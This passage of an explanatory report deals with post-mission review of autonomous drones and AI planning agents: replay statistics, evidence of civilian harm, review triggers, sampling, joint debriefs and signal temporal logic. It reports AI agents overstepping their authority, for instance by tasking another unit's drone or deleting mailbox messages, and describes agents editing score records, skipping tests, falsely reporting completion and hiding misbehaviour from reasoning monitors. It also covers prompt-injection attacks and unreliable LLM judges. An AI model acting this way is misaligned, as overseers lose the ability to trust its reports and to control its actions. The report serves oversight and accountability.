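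Engineers can still run the agent many times to estimate how likely it is to repeat an action. Suppose they replay the invented planning agent 100 times from just before it tasked the neighbouring unit's drone, and it tasks the drone again in 30 of those runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for how often it would do so in those conditions is 22 to 40 per cent. If it does so in none of the 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. The log remains the evidence that the agent tasked the drone on the mission itself.

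The replayed agent must not have access to live tools, or it might task the real drone again. Engineers give it the recorded tool responses instead. This works until the agent makes a call it did not make on the mission. No recorded response exists for that call, so engineers have to invent one, and the rest of the run is a simulation. They can reduce this problem by restoring the recorded state before each step and examining only the next action.

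### How far to trust written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is sometimes very informative, but it is not always a reliable explanation of what the agent did. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which OpenAI models wrote about cheating on a task before they did it. One agent planned in its reasoning to pass an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. But Baker and colleagues also found that penalising a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide the misbehaviour. A trace with no sign of a bad plan is therefore weak evidence that there was none, especially if developers trained the model on how its reasoning looked.

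A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints into test questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. When METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's July 2026 incident, it examined what the agents did and how they worked together, as well as their reasoning.

Reviewers can treat written reasoning much as they would a witness statement. Suppose the invented planning agent wrote that the neighbouring unit's drone was closer to the target, and then tasked that drone. This is a useful lead, which engineers can test by changing the distances and replaying the step. If the agent wrote nothing about who owned the drone, reviewers cannot conclude that it overlooked the limit. An explanation requested after the mission deserves less weight, because the model generates it as new text and may have no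 record of the calculation that led to the action.

### Evidence from outside the system

Even a complete trace records only what the system sensed and did. The hypothetical drone logged an attack on a radar when it had hit a lorry, and the mission would count as a success if nobody examined the wreckage. Staff who assess the damage can compare images from before and after the strike, preferably taken with a different sensor, because the original one may make the lorry look like a radar again. The analyst should preferably not know the classifier's label.

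Reports from civilians may contain information that military sensors missed. In Kwik's hypothetical case of the targeting adviser, officers use the system for a month before a report by a non-governmental organisation reveals that many of the approved targets were civilian. CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Civilian Harm Report* says its assessments sometimes differ from those of such organisations partly because CENTCOM uses classified reporting that they cannot see. Outside investigators can speak to relatives and witnesses whom the military has not interviewed.

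Sources can also give conflicting accounts of a strike. Airwars, an organisation that investigates civilian harm, examined a US strike in Iraq in February 2024. Most of its sources said that two named victims did not belong to any armed group, but one listed them as martyrs of a brigade. Reviewers therefore need to keep the original statements and record their reasons for preferring one to another, as they would with conflicting sensor data.

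The way militaries classify events may also hide patterns. Kwik cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan (2024), who criticize militaries for too readily describing civilian deaths as accidents when the cause may lie in their targeting practices, such as relying on outdated intelligence or on how people appear to behave. If staff close each file as an accident without recording which source or software contributed to it, later reviewers cannot see when the same source or software contributed to several of them.

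The February 2024 strikes show how this can happen with AI. On the night of 2 February, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said machine-learning software had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was no indication of its use in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was among those Moore had described (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

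If investigators had no way of linking the strike to the software, finding no indication of AI proves very little. The spokesperson's answer does not rule out a record, which may be in a database that the investigators never searched. But Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and says that the assessments did not examine the technology used to choose targets.

In 2019 US forces hit a vehicle near the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, killing two men and maiming a third. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing imagery with AI, had detected the vehicle after people missed it. The public learned of the software's role only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The military had rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second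 review.

A record of the software used can be simple. According to Airwars, by 2025 the US agency that analyses satellite imagery had created a standard notice for intelligence products generated by AI. The notice would help after a strike only if staff copied it into the target file, with the software version and the original output, and gave the damage assessment the same reference number.

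## Choosing missions to review and bringing commanders, lawyers and engineers together

A unit that keeps usable records soon has more than its staff can study. Software can compare every position log with the permitted area overnight, but people still have to meet to find out what the operator thought he was looking at and whether the limits made sense. They have time for only a limited number of these meetings. A mission may warrant one because something unusual happened on it, because it was selected at random, or because reports from several units form a pattern.

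### Events that should always lead to a review

In the Dutch army, the commander writes an after-action report after every engagement, whatever its outcome. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025) describes how the commander expands a first report of a few keywords into the full one. One interviewee admitted that not all of the reports are well written. Staff assess the damage only in some cases, but a military police officer attached to the mission forwards every report of weapons use to the public prosecutor.

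The study is a master's thesis at Radboud University, based on three policy documents and eleven interviews with commanders, lawyers, policymakers and AI specialists, including a Ukrainian drone commander. The Dutch army was still experimenting with autonomy at the time, so the interviewees mostly described procedures designed for soldiers and judged how well those procedures would work for machines.

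A rule tied to engagements would bring the invented patrol's strike on the lorry to review. It would miss the planning agent's use of a neighbouring unit's drone, because nobody fired a shot. A unit with autonomous systems needs a longer list of triggers:

- harm to civilians or friendly forces, or a credible report of it
- a breach of any limit, even a harmless one
- a lost link
- an operator who overrides the system or aborts its action
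- a missing or damaged trace

A lost link should trigger a review because nobody could supervise the system while the link was down. An operator override should too, because either the system or the operator was about to make a mistake, and reviewers can learn from both. Missing logs must also trigger a review, or a unit could avoid one by losing its logs.

Planners can add review triggers based on their own risk assessment. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, compiled 565 questions for the US Navy's research office, drawing on hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They want commanders to use the questions as a checklist before an operation. One group covers whether a mission's length or area could invalidate the earlier risk assessment. Planners can also use these questions after a mission to decide whether it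 needs review. If the staff assessed the risk of a 90-minute patrol and the drone stayed up for three hours, somebody should look at the last 90 minutes.

Triggers can also go off too often. If the link drops on a third of all flights, nobody will hold a full meeting each time. An engineer can spend 15 minutes reviewing the trace and call the others only if the drone failed to do what the order required. A mission that harms people should always get a full review.

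The bigger weakness is that somebody has to notice an event before it can trigger a review. The strike on the lorry will not trigger one until someone examines the wreckage or a relative complains. The planning agent's deviation produced useful images, so people are unlikely to report it.

### Drawing missions at random

Reviewers can look for such hidden deviations by examining a random sample of missions. Suppose three missions involved a deviation that set off no trigger, and the reviewers draw 10 per cent of all missions. Each of the three has a 90 per cent chance of being left out. The chance that all three are left out is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so the reviewers have about a 27 per cent chance of drawing at least one.

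Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers recognise every deviation they see. If they overlook three in ten, the chance of finding one falls to about 20 per cent. Random sampling is a poor way to find a handful of bad missions, since reviewers would need to review 54 per cent of all missions to have a 90 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the three.

Random sampling is better at showing how common a problem is. If reviewers find deviations on 6 of 30 randomly drawn missions, the problem is widespread, regardless of what the triggers have picked up. If they find none in 30, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent, but it is unlikely to be higher. Careful sampling over several hundred missions also gives an estimate of how often the system makes mistakes in ordinary use. Staff need that estimate to judge whether a cluster of errors is unusual.

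Someone outside the unit should randomly select missions for review after they have ended, so that crews cannot know in advance which flights will be reviewed. The sample can include a larger share of missions flown in a new region or in the first weeks after a software update. Staff then have to correct for this oversampling when they estimate the overall error rate.

### Seeing a pattern across units

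Some faults are invisible to any single unit. Suppose a drone normally misidentifies its target on 0.5 per cent of missions. A platoon that flies 40 missions in a month has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.995^40), so a platoon commander who sees one has no particular reason to think that anything is wrong with the drone.

Now suppose that 12 platoons each fly 40 missions and each has one error. Together they have 12 errors in 480 missions, compared with the 2.4 expected at the background rate. If that rate had not changed, the chance of 12 or more errors would be about 1 in 120,000 under a Poisson model, which assumes that rare events occur independently at a constant average rate. One error in 40 missions would look ordinary to each commander, but the staff officer who adds up their reports has very strong evidence that the error rate has risen.

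She does not need to wait for all 12. The chance of five or more errors in the 200 missions of five platoons would already be only about 1 in 270. The conclusion depends on the background rate, which may be only an estimate from the test range. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 12 or more errors would be about 1 in 250, which is still a good reason to investigate. Staff who search the reports for dozens of possible patterns should require stronger evidence, because a few clusters will appear by chance.

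In Kwik's hypothetical case of the drones and the regional clothing, each platoon commander dismisses an isolated error. He argues that if the commanders had seen each other's reports, they could have connected the errors with the local population before the month ended. Finding the exact cause takes laboratory work, but they would have known enough to take precautions. So would a commander whose own drones had never made the mistake, because those drones run the same software.

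Reports therefore have to reach neighbouring units immediately, so that each commander can act without waiting for headquarters. They also have to reach senior officers, who use them to spot patterns across a region, and the state's weapons reviewers, who use them to decide whether their earlier approval still holds. Kwik concedes that such a system needs dedicated staff and communications, and that tracking civilian harm after every attack may take surveillance aircraft away from other work.

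The reports also have to be comparable, so each needs to give the software version, the conditions, what the system labelled the object and what the object turned out to be. Units must report how many missions they flew as well as how many errors they found. Twelve errors in 480 missions are alarming, but twelve in 48,000 would be far fewer than the 240 expected at the background rate.

Recording unchecked missions as harmless can distort the estimated error rate. When Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in 2015, the explosion killed dozens of civilians. An interviewee told Schipper that the early reports listed the collateral damage as "none" when "unknown" would have been accurate. In a pooled database, "none" counts as a mission that somebody checked and found harmless. If staff have checked 120 of 480 strikes and found 3 errors, the best estimate of the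 error rate is 2.5 per cent, but recording the other 360 as harmless makes it appear to be 0.6 per cent.

Pooling incident records can reveal recurring causes of civilian harm. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) drew on their research organisation's study of several thousand incidents to describe how such harm happens. In one recurring pattern, operators lose track of a vehicle and then follow a civilian one in its place. In another, they concentrate so hard on the target that they miss people walking into the area. They also point out that a precise weapon does not protect civilians whom the attackers have mistaken for the enemy. A unit with one case of following the wrong vehicle might blame the crew, but a command with fifty can look for a fault in its tracking methods. The incidents come from military operations in general, so they do not show how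 often AI makes these mistakes.

Someone has to keep the pooled reports and have time to read them. The United States set out to build an institution to do this after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. A year later the Pentagon published an action plan that created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and put specialists in the military commands, and in December 2022 Congress wrote the centre into law. In March 2025 American news organisations reported that the Pentagon was preparing to close the centre and the policy office that oversaw the programme. The centre could lose most of its staff even if it continued to exist by law. Individual commands could go on collecting reports without it, but there might then be nobody looking for a fault that appeared once in the Middle East and once in Africa.

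### The review meeting

Letendre (2020), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, urges commanders to put lawyers and engineers in one room and make them talk to each other. She is a lawyer and dean of the faculty at the US Air Force Academy. To show how hard technical language can be for lawyers to follow, she quotes a Marine drone commander who uses more than twenty abbreviations in a short description of his equipment. Her advice concerns the design of new weapons, but the same people also need to understand one another in a post-mission review.

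The chair should come from outside the unit, because the commander's order may be part of the problem. Before the meeting, engineers circulate the timeline, and the operator writes down what he remembers before watching the replay, because afterward he may not be able to separate the recording from his own memory. His account can still be wrong, as it was when the crew of the USS Vincennes remembered a descent that never took place.

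**What was authorised?** The legal adviser reads out the limits in force on the day of the mission from the stored copy, and the commander explains what the mission was for. They settle any unclear definitions before the engineers show the results. If the participants define when the countdown to the drone's return deadline started only after hearing that the drone missed it by four seconds, they may be tempted to choose the definition that clears the drone.

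**What happened?** An engineer goes through the timeline and points out the gaps. The operator and the intelligence analyst add what they knew at each moment. One of Schipper's interviewees looked forward to replaying missions from logs in a simulator, because logs have "no bias or reticence". Logs do have that advantage over a frightened witness, but they can be incomplete, and people choose what goes into the simulator.

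**Why do the two differ?** The participants list possible explanations and the evidence that would decide between them. For the lorry, the classifier may have been wrong, the screen may not have shown how close the second label's score was to the first, or an intelligence report may have led the operator to expect a radar on that road. The meeting will seldom settle which explanation is right, but the participants can decide who runs which test.

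When the review considers what should change, it may need to set a temporary limit for the next day's flight, long before anyone knows the cause of the problem. The chair should keep that decision separate from any permanent change. Otherwise, the temporary limit may stay in force for years because nobody remembers why it was set.

Each action needs one named person, a date and a way to show that the work is complete. For example, "Look into the return timer" is too vague to go on the list, but "The unit's software engineer will measure the return delay on three drones by Friday and send the results to the legal adviser" is specific enough.

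The Army's rule of thumb is to spend half the meeting on what to do next time. When participants also need a machine's logs explained to them, that is realistic only if the engineers have finished the reconstruction beforehand. The record should include the reasons of anyone who disagrees with a finding, because they may turn out to be right on later missions.

### Who contributes what, and who decides

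Everyone at the review may question the facts, but some have more authority than others to decide what happens next. States divide this authority differently, and the table gives one workable arrangement.

| Participant | Contributes | May decide |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The purpose of the mission and the grounds for its limits | To tighten the unit's limits or stop using the system |
| Legal reviewer | The rules in force and the conditions of the legal review | Whether the findings call for a new legal review |
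| Engineer | The trace, the software version and the results of replays | Whether the data can support a technical conclusion |
| Operator | What was on the screen, what else was going on and what he expected | Nothing about the outcome, but he may correct the account |
| Intelligence analyst | What the target really was and what was known before the strike | To correct the target file and warn others who use it |
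| Manufacturer | The design, known faults and similar reports from other customers | Which repairs to offer |

The engineer may know how to change a limit in a few minutes but has no authority to do so. The lawyer who advised the commander before the mission may be reluctant to find fault with their own advice, so a second lawyer should examine that advice if the order itself is in question.

Letendre supplies questions for lawyers to put to engineers about a new weapon. They ask how much autonomy it has, whether this varies with the mission or the surroundings, how scientists tested it, and how far the autonomy will go in expected use. After the invented patrol, a lawyer could make them more specific:

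- Which functions was the drone performing without approval when it found the lorry?
- Had anybody tested those functions in this terrain and light?
- Did the screen leave out anything the classifier had calculated?
- Could another unit's drone make the same mistake tomorrow?

She wrote a companion article for engineers and published it in the proceedings of a drone conference, because few engineers read law reviews. For the invented patrol, an engineer might ask the lawyer:

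- Does the time limit run from the last message received or from the moment the drone detected the loss?
- Did the order permit attacks on radars, or on anything the software labelled a radar?
- What must an operator see before his confirmation counts?
- Which changes to the software would require a new legal review?

These questions are useful only if the people asking them can understand the answers. Schipper's interviewees said that very few people understood both military operations and programming, and one described a barrier of language and culture between people in the two fields. Another wanted lawyers who could read technical information. The Dutch defence ministry was discussing whether to train legal advisers in operational units to do quick legal reviews of software updates. Advisers with this training would also be useful at post-mission review meetings.

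### Evidence that debriefs work

There is good evidence that people perform better after a structured debrief. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples, with 2,136 participants, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013). To qualify, a debrief had to involve the participants actively, focus on specific events, use more than one source of information and aim at improvement rather than judgement or punishment. Performance was about 25 per cent better with debriefs. The averages differed by 0.67 standard deviations (d = 0.67), so if scores follow a normal curve, the average participant with a debrief did better than about 75 per cent of those without one.

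In 2021, Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur published a larger meta-analysis of 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. They found an overall effect of 0.79. By the same reasoning, the average participant who had a review did better than about 79 per cent of those who had none.

These figures concern people who reviewed their own performance, usually in training, and then did better. A commander and an operator may well benefit in the same way, but the classifier will keep scoring that lorry 0.93 until an engineer changes something. Most of the studies also measured ordinary task performance, whereas a post-mission review often concerns an error that might occur once in hundreds of missions. A debrief could improve the operator's average score without making that error any less likely.

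Jonathan Dodge, Roli Khanna and colleagues adapted the Army's after-action review for people assessing an AI agent, and called the result After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). The assessor watches part of the agent's activity, says what she expects it to do, compares this with what it does, and uses an explanation of the agent's decision to work out why. In two studies published in 2021, participants used the method to assess agents that had learned to play a strategy game. They said it helped them organise their thoughts, and some used the explanations to show that the agent's own predictions were wrong. The studies were qualitative, so they cannot show how much the method improved anyone's judgement.

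Another study, led by Khanna in 2022, compared people who assessed an agent using AAR/AI with people who assessed it without. The AAR/AI group found more of the agent's faults and raised fewer false alarms. On average, its members were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault.

That result is a good reason to give reviewers a fixed set of questions and have them state their expectations before they watch the replay. It is weaker evidence of how often they would find a fault in a weapon, because the assessors knew the game well, had explanations to consult, and did not have careers depending on the answer. None of this research tested a joint meeting of commanders, lawyers and engineers, so the case for bringing them together rests on what each of them knows.

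### Candour and discipline

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's condition that a debrief should aim at improvement is hard to meet after somebody has died. Soldiers may feel that an honest report means "turning in a comrade", as one of Schipper's interviewees put it. Another said that people remember selectively when punishment is possible. The Dutch ministry has responded by working moral dilemmas into training exercises to get soldiers used to discussing them. It has also opened channels outside the chain of command, including confidential advisers, but one interviewee said that how to get people to fill in the reports correctly was still a major question.

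One remedy is to hold separate inquiries. Safety investigators take statements in confidence and look for ways to prevent a recurrence, while legal investigators take their own statements and consider responsibility. Both receive a copy of the trace. The US armed forces already separate the two inquiries after many aircraft accidents. Confidentiality has limits because states have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes. The chair should therefore explain what she would have to pass on before anyone speaks.

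Under the Dutch arrangement, the ministry must stop its own inquiry and leave the matter to the public prosecutor if a crime appears likely. This keeps the military from investigating itself, but it could stop the search for a technical fault while other units keep using the same software. A prosecutor and a ministry could agree in advance to let engineers test other copies of the software, using a copy of the trace, as long as they don't interview witnesses.

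An inquiry into lawfulness may also end before engineers learn what needs to be fixed. Schipper describes an internal Dutch investigation in which officials find that civilians died, but that the troops followed every procedure and attacked a legitimate military target. They judge the attack lawful, and the ministry may then choose to compensate the families. Post-mission reviewers would still need to find out whether a machine's error contributed to the deaths. If it did, the procedure or the machine may need to change.

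### Manufacturers, secrecy and staff time

The company that built a system often understands it best but also has the most to lose if it proves faulty, so it may look first for an operator's mistake. A commander may likewise prefer to blame the software. The company's engineers should therefore provide data and answer questions, while an engineer who works for neither the company nor the unit repeats the important tests. The company's engineers should leave before the others decide whether the system deviated or may fly again.

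This works only if the company hands over the data. The Ukrainian commander in Schipper's study said that some manufacturers of unmanned systems will not share their target libraries because they face so much competition. Dutch interviewees wanted the ministry to own the data and algorithms, or at least to be able to verify them. Buyers can get access most easily before the sale. Stumborg and colleagues suggest turning their risk questions, some of which concern logs for analysis after an operation, into contractual requirements that the buyer can test. A contract could specify which logs the manufacturer must decode, how quickly, and whether the buyer may show them to an independent engineer.

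In the Dutch forces, a single procurement agency, COMMIT, handles all dealings with industry. This suits the purchase of a tank that will serve for thirty years, but it is slow when an operator finds a fault and wants to know within a day whether other customers have seen it. Schipper suggests that the agency may have to give up its control over all such contact. A smaller change would be to let it approve a standing arrangement for named engineers on both sides to exchange fault reports directly.

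Secrecy can exclude people the review needs. An engineer may lack clearance for the intelligence that led to the strike, and a coalition partner may refuse to share its rules of engagement. Staff can often prepare a version of the material that leaves out the secret details but is still enough for the review. To find out why the classifier mistook the lorry for a radar, an engineer needs the image, the camera settings and the software version, but seldom needs the location or the identity of the source who reported a radar there. If the missing information could change the finding, the chair should record that the engineer did not have it.

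Staff time limits how many missions can be reviewed. If a full review takes 20 hours of preparation and a two-hour meeting of six people, it uses 32 hours of staff time. Reviewing a 10 per cent sample of 480 missions would then take 1,536 hours, close to a year's work for one person, and reviewing missions that set off a trigger would add to that. Kwik relays criticisms by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who found that the US military already devoted too few resources to collecting data after attacks and that the data was often incomplete.

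Some of the work can be automated. One Dutch interviewee wanted software that would list the day's targets, with times and coordinates, and send the list to higher command at the press of a button. It would save hours of typing and could also flag every breach of a numerical limit. But if a weapon mistook a lorry for a radar, the software would still list a radar, so the time saved is best spent checking what the weapons actually hit.

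## Deciding whether behaviour was a deviation

Once the participants in a review have a timeline they trust, they have to decide whether anything on it was a deviation. They can do this by answering five questions in order:

1. Which constraint applied at that moment?
2. What happened, according to the record?
3. Did the system meet the constraint as written?
4. Did it meet the constraint's purpose?
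5. How certain are these answers?

Working in this sequence reduces the effect of hindsight. People who already know that a strike hit a civilian lorry may read the order more strictly than they would have before launch. Reviewers must use the limit in force at the minute the behaviour occurred. If the commander had enlarged the invented patrol's box by radio at 06:40, reviewers would compare a position logged at 06:50 with the larger box.

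They should then state the facts without a verdict, writing "the drone was outside the box for 18 seconds, by up to 140 m" rather than "the drone strayed", which already contains a judgement. If they discover only now that a limit has two reasonable readings, and the system passes under one but not the other, they should report both results and ask the commander to correct the order.

The commander's intent is part of the authorisation, so a system can exceed its authority while staying within every numerical limit. The purpose of a limit can also make a breach less serious. Suppose the commander drew the eastern edge of the box to keep the drone out of an air corridor, and the western edge only for convenience. A drone that crosses the western edge has still deviated, because nobody could rely on a limit that a machine may ignore whenever this seems harmless. But reviewers can give that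 breach a lower priority. To do so, they need a record, made before launch, of both the limits and their purpose.

Reviewers may record the finding as "undetermined", for example when the log is blank for the seconds that matter. They should then name the evidence that would settle the question. If they write "no deviation" instead, they distort the pooled figures, just as staff do when they record unchecked strikes as harmless.

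### Deviation and harm are separate findings

| | Harm | No known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The drone strikes a civilian lorry | The drone leaves its box and returns safely |
| No deviation | The drone destroys a real radar and kills a shepherd behind it | The drone patrols its box and flies home |

The law of armed conflict permits some attacks that are expected to harm civilians, so a death does not by itself prove that a system went beyond its limits. In the shepherd's case, suppose the classifier scored the radar 0.97, the operator confirmed it, and the drone kept to every other limit. If reviewers called the strike a deviation because somebody died, engineers would look for a fault in software that had followed the order, and the order would still not require anyone to check for people nearby.

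A good result does not excuse a deviation either. The planning agent obtained useful images from the neighbouring unit's drone, but another time the same behaviour could take a drone away from a convoy it was protecting. Dangerous behaviour can also be repeated many times before it causes harm. If each excursion outside the box had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a collision, there would still be a 67 per cent chance of no collisions in 20 excursions (0.98^20).

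*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, makes a similar distinction in tests of software agents on simulated office and engineering tasks. It counts a loss of control only if an agent takes an action outside its authorised set, the action changes something observable, and no safeguard stops the change. An agent that fails at its task while staying within its authority does not meet this definition, and neither does one that only considers a forbidden action.

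Their definition is too narrow for a post-mission review because it leaves out attempts that a safeguard blocked. Reviewers should record those as near misses. An agent that a runtime check has stopped thirty times may eventually try something the check doesn't cover.

### Kinds of deviation

Reviewers should record what kind of deviation they found, since this affects whom they need to question next.

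- **Crossing a limit:** the drone flies 140 m beyond its box.
- **Taking an unapproved action:** an agent with permission to sort a mailbox deletes messages from it, which is one of the breaches possible in Ying and colleagues' simulation.
- **Failing to take a required action in time:** the drone begins its return after the deadline.
- **Satisfying the wording while defeating the purpose:** an agent told to raise a model's test score edits the record of the score.
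- **Human use outside the authorisation:** a platoon leader sends the drone after a mortar team, although the order covers only radars.

When a person exceeds the authorisation, the machine may have worked correctly, and engineers could waste weeks looking for a fault in it. An agent that defeats the purpose of a limit is harder to catch because it can pass every numerical check. Ying and colleagues also describe "false completion", in which an agent reports that it has finished while something it started is still running, so reviewers have to inspect the agent's tools after the mission as well as read its final report.

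### Turning a rule into a measurement

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) explains that engineers use it to specify what a system must do when its software interacts with the physical world. Signal temporal logic can show whether a system kept a rule, and it also gives a number, called robustness, that measures the margin by which the system kept or broke it.

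To apply the rule "always stay inside the box", reviewers first calculate the drone's signed distance to the boundary at each moment. *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (2014) uses the usual convention, in which the distance is positive inside the permitted set and negative outside it. If x runs from 0 to 4,000 m across the box and y from 0 to 3,000 m up it, the distance d for a drone inside the box is the smallest of four numbers:

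d = min(x, 4,000 − x, y, 3,000 − y)

At x = 3,800 and y = 1,000, the drone is 200 m inside. At x = 4,140 and the same y, the formula gives −140 m. The rule requires d to be at least zero at every moment, which engineers write as G(d ≥ 0), where G stands for "globally". Its robustness is the minimum of d over the whole flight:

robustness = min over time of d(t)

Suppose five readings of d are 600, 200, −90, −140 and 50 m. The robustness is the minimum, −140 m, whereas the average, 124 m, would hide the breach. For a rule that something must happen at least once, such as passing over a checkpoint, the robustness is the maximum over time. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), a positive value means that the system met the rule, a negative value means that it broke the rule, and zero is inconclusive.

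Robustness also helps show how certain a finding is. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines the underlying idea as how far a signal could change before the verdict changed. The position log would have to be wrong by at least 140 m to clear the drone. Satellite positioning is normally accurate to a few metres, so the finding is reliable unless somebody interfered with the satellite signal. If the robustness were −3 m and the position could be wrong by 5 m either way, the finding would be undetermined.

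The minimum does not reflect how long a drone spent outside the box. A drone that strayed up to 140 m outside for ten minutes would get the same −140 m as one that did so for 18 seconds, so reviewers should also report the time. A single faulty reading can also set the minimum. Engineers can often spot one by comparing it with the readings just before and after, since a drone with a top speed of 40 metres a second cannot travel 140 m in a second.

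A log with gaps may contain too little data to decide whether a system met a rule. Deshmukh and colleagues worked out how to monitor such partial traces. In the 12-second gap considered earlier, the drone could have flown at most 480 m. If it was 300 m inside the boundary at both ends of the gap, it cannot have left, because reaching the edge and coming back would have taken 600 m of flight. If it was only 200 m inside at both ends, the round trip would have been 400 m, so reviewers cannot rule out an excursion.

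### Judging the invented patrol

| Event | Limit | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Left the box | Stay inside the box | −140 m | Deviation, no known harm |
| (b) Returned late | Begin the return within 25 seconds of losing the link | 25 − 29 = −4 seconds | Deviation, no known harm |
| (c) Struck the lorry | Score at least 0.90 | 0.93 − 0.90 = +0.03 | Limit met |
| (c) Struck the lorry | Operator confirms the target | Confirmed | Limit met |
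| (c) Struck the lorry | Target is a mobile radar | Civilian lorry | Deviation with harm |
| (d) Tasked a neighbour's drone | Task only its own unit's sensors | Another unit's drone | Deviation, no known harm |

For event (b), reviewers subtract the time since the link failed from 25 seconds, for as long as the drone has not begun its return. The result is lowest, at −4 seconds, when the return begins. This finding depends more on definitions than the one about the box. If the order had counted from when the drone detected the loss, and detection had taken five seconds, the delay would have been 24 seconds and the drone would have met its deadline.

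The strike on the lorry passed the score check by 0.03, but the order also required the target to be a mobile radar. Signal temporal logic cannot check that condition, because reviewers have to examine the wreckage to learn what was hit. If the commander had authorised attacks on "objects the software labels as radars", the strike would have complied with the order's wording, and reviewers could have called it a deviation only by relying on the order's purpose.

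The legal adviser has to consider separately whether anyone broke the law, because an attacker who took the feasible precautions and made an honest mistake may have acted lawfully despite this finding.

The deviation in the planning agent's tasking cannot be measured by degree, because the drone either belonged to the agent's unit or did not. Reviewers should write "no known harm" until they have asked the neighbouring commander what her drone was supposed to be doing at the time.

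A single number combining these results for the mission would depend on the units used. In signal temporal logic, when several rules must all hold, the combined robustness is the smallest of their separate values. Here that would be −140, because the distance is in metres. In kilometres the excursion would score −0.14, and the late return, at −4, would look like the worst breach. To compare them, the commander first has to decide how large a breach of each limit she would consider equally serious. If she chose 500 m and 10 seconds, the excursion would score −0.28 and the late return −0.4.

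### Judging an agent's whole sequence of steps

One forbidden tool call is enough to show that the planning agent deviated. But an agent can also exceed its authority through steps that each look acceptable, or reach the right answer by a route nobody would have approved. Richard and colleagues warn that grading only the outcome hides failures along the way, such as unsafe actions and calls to tools that don't exist.

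Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give an example in which an agent answers the same question about a program twice. In one run it searches the code, reads the file and answers from what it found. In the other it gives the same answer from memory. Both answers are correct, but the agent that relied on memory would have given the same answer even if the code had changed. A planning agent that reports a bridge as intact without checking the latest images has the same problem.

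Reviewers can catch deviations with rules about sequences of actions. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids an agent from accessing data while unauthenticated. Other rules cover the whole run. *Agents as Software* (2026) mentions budgets, which an agent can exceed through a series of purchases, each small enough to be allowed on its own.

Software checks such a rule by converting the relevant lines of the log into simple events and going through them in order. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) use the rule that a destructive action needs earlier approval. In one recorded run, an agent searched a database, read an entry, got approval to delete it and then did so. The software ignores the search and the reading, finds the approval before the deletion, and passes the run. It flags another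 run in which an agent exported data with no approval in the log.

The rule should also tie each approval to a particular object and period. If an operator on a patrol confirms one vehicle at 06:30, that must not count as approval to attack another at 07:10.

Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules of this kind to recordings of agents under attack by hidden instructions. In one collection, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs. For banking tasks, the figures were 97.4 and 79.2 per cent. The recordings contained no approvals, so the software could not distinguish an authorised payment from an unauthorised one. A military unit that fails to log approvals would have the same problem.

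Converting the log into events can also introduce errors. The researchers used the letters "ack" to recognise approvals, but found that this also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Reviewers should therefore compare a sample of the events with the original log before relying on the results.

Reviewers can see the whole run, whereas a runtime check has to decide while the agent is still working. If a rule requires a citation to follow every search eventually, nobody can say the agent has broken it until the run is over. Elkoussy and Perez leave such rules for a check after the run.

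They also combine the results into a compliance score between 0 and 1, weighting each rule. The score is useful for comparing models but a poor way to judge a mission. With twenty equally weighted rules, an agent that broke only the ban on firing without confirmation would score 0.95.

### Using a language model as the judge

Some questions, such as whether an agent summarised an intelligence report fairly, are hard to write as rules. For these, developers often give the trace and a written policy to another language model and use it to assess whether the agent complied. The model can process thousands of traces overnight, but its assessments are not reliable enough to use alone.

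*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 model-based judges against experts' labels for 1,302 recorded runs of agents that used websites. No judge did best on every kind of task, and even the most precise was wrong on 30 per cent of the runs it called successful. Fixed rules were wrong on only 16 per cent of the runs they called successful, but they missed 44 per cent of the real successes.

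Their judges also looked for unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, which is closer to looking for deviations. When one small model flagged a run for such actions, it was right only about 7 per cent of the time. The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested newer judges by rewording the policy. Three people checked that each rewording kept the meaning. For one of the four small models tested, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed verdicts 9.1 percentage points more often than asking the same question again. When the researchers made the policy more lenient, almost every changed verdict went from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should.

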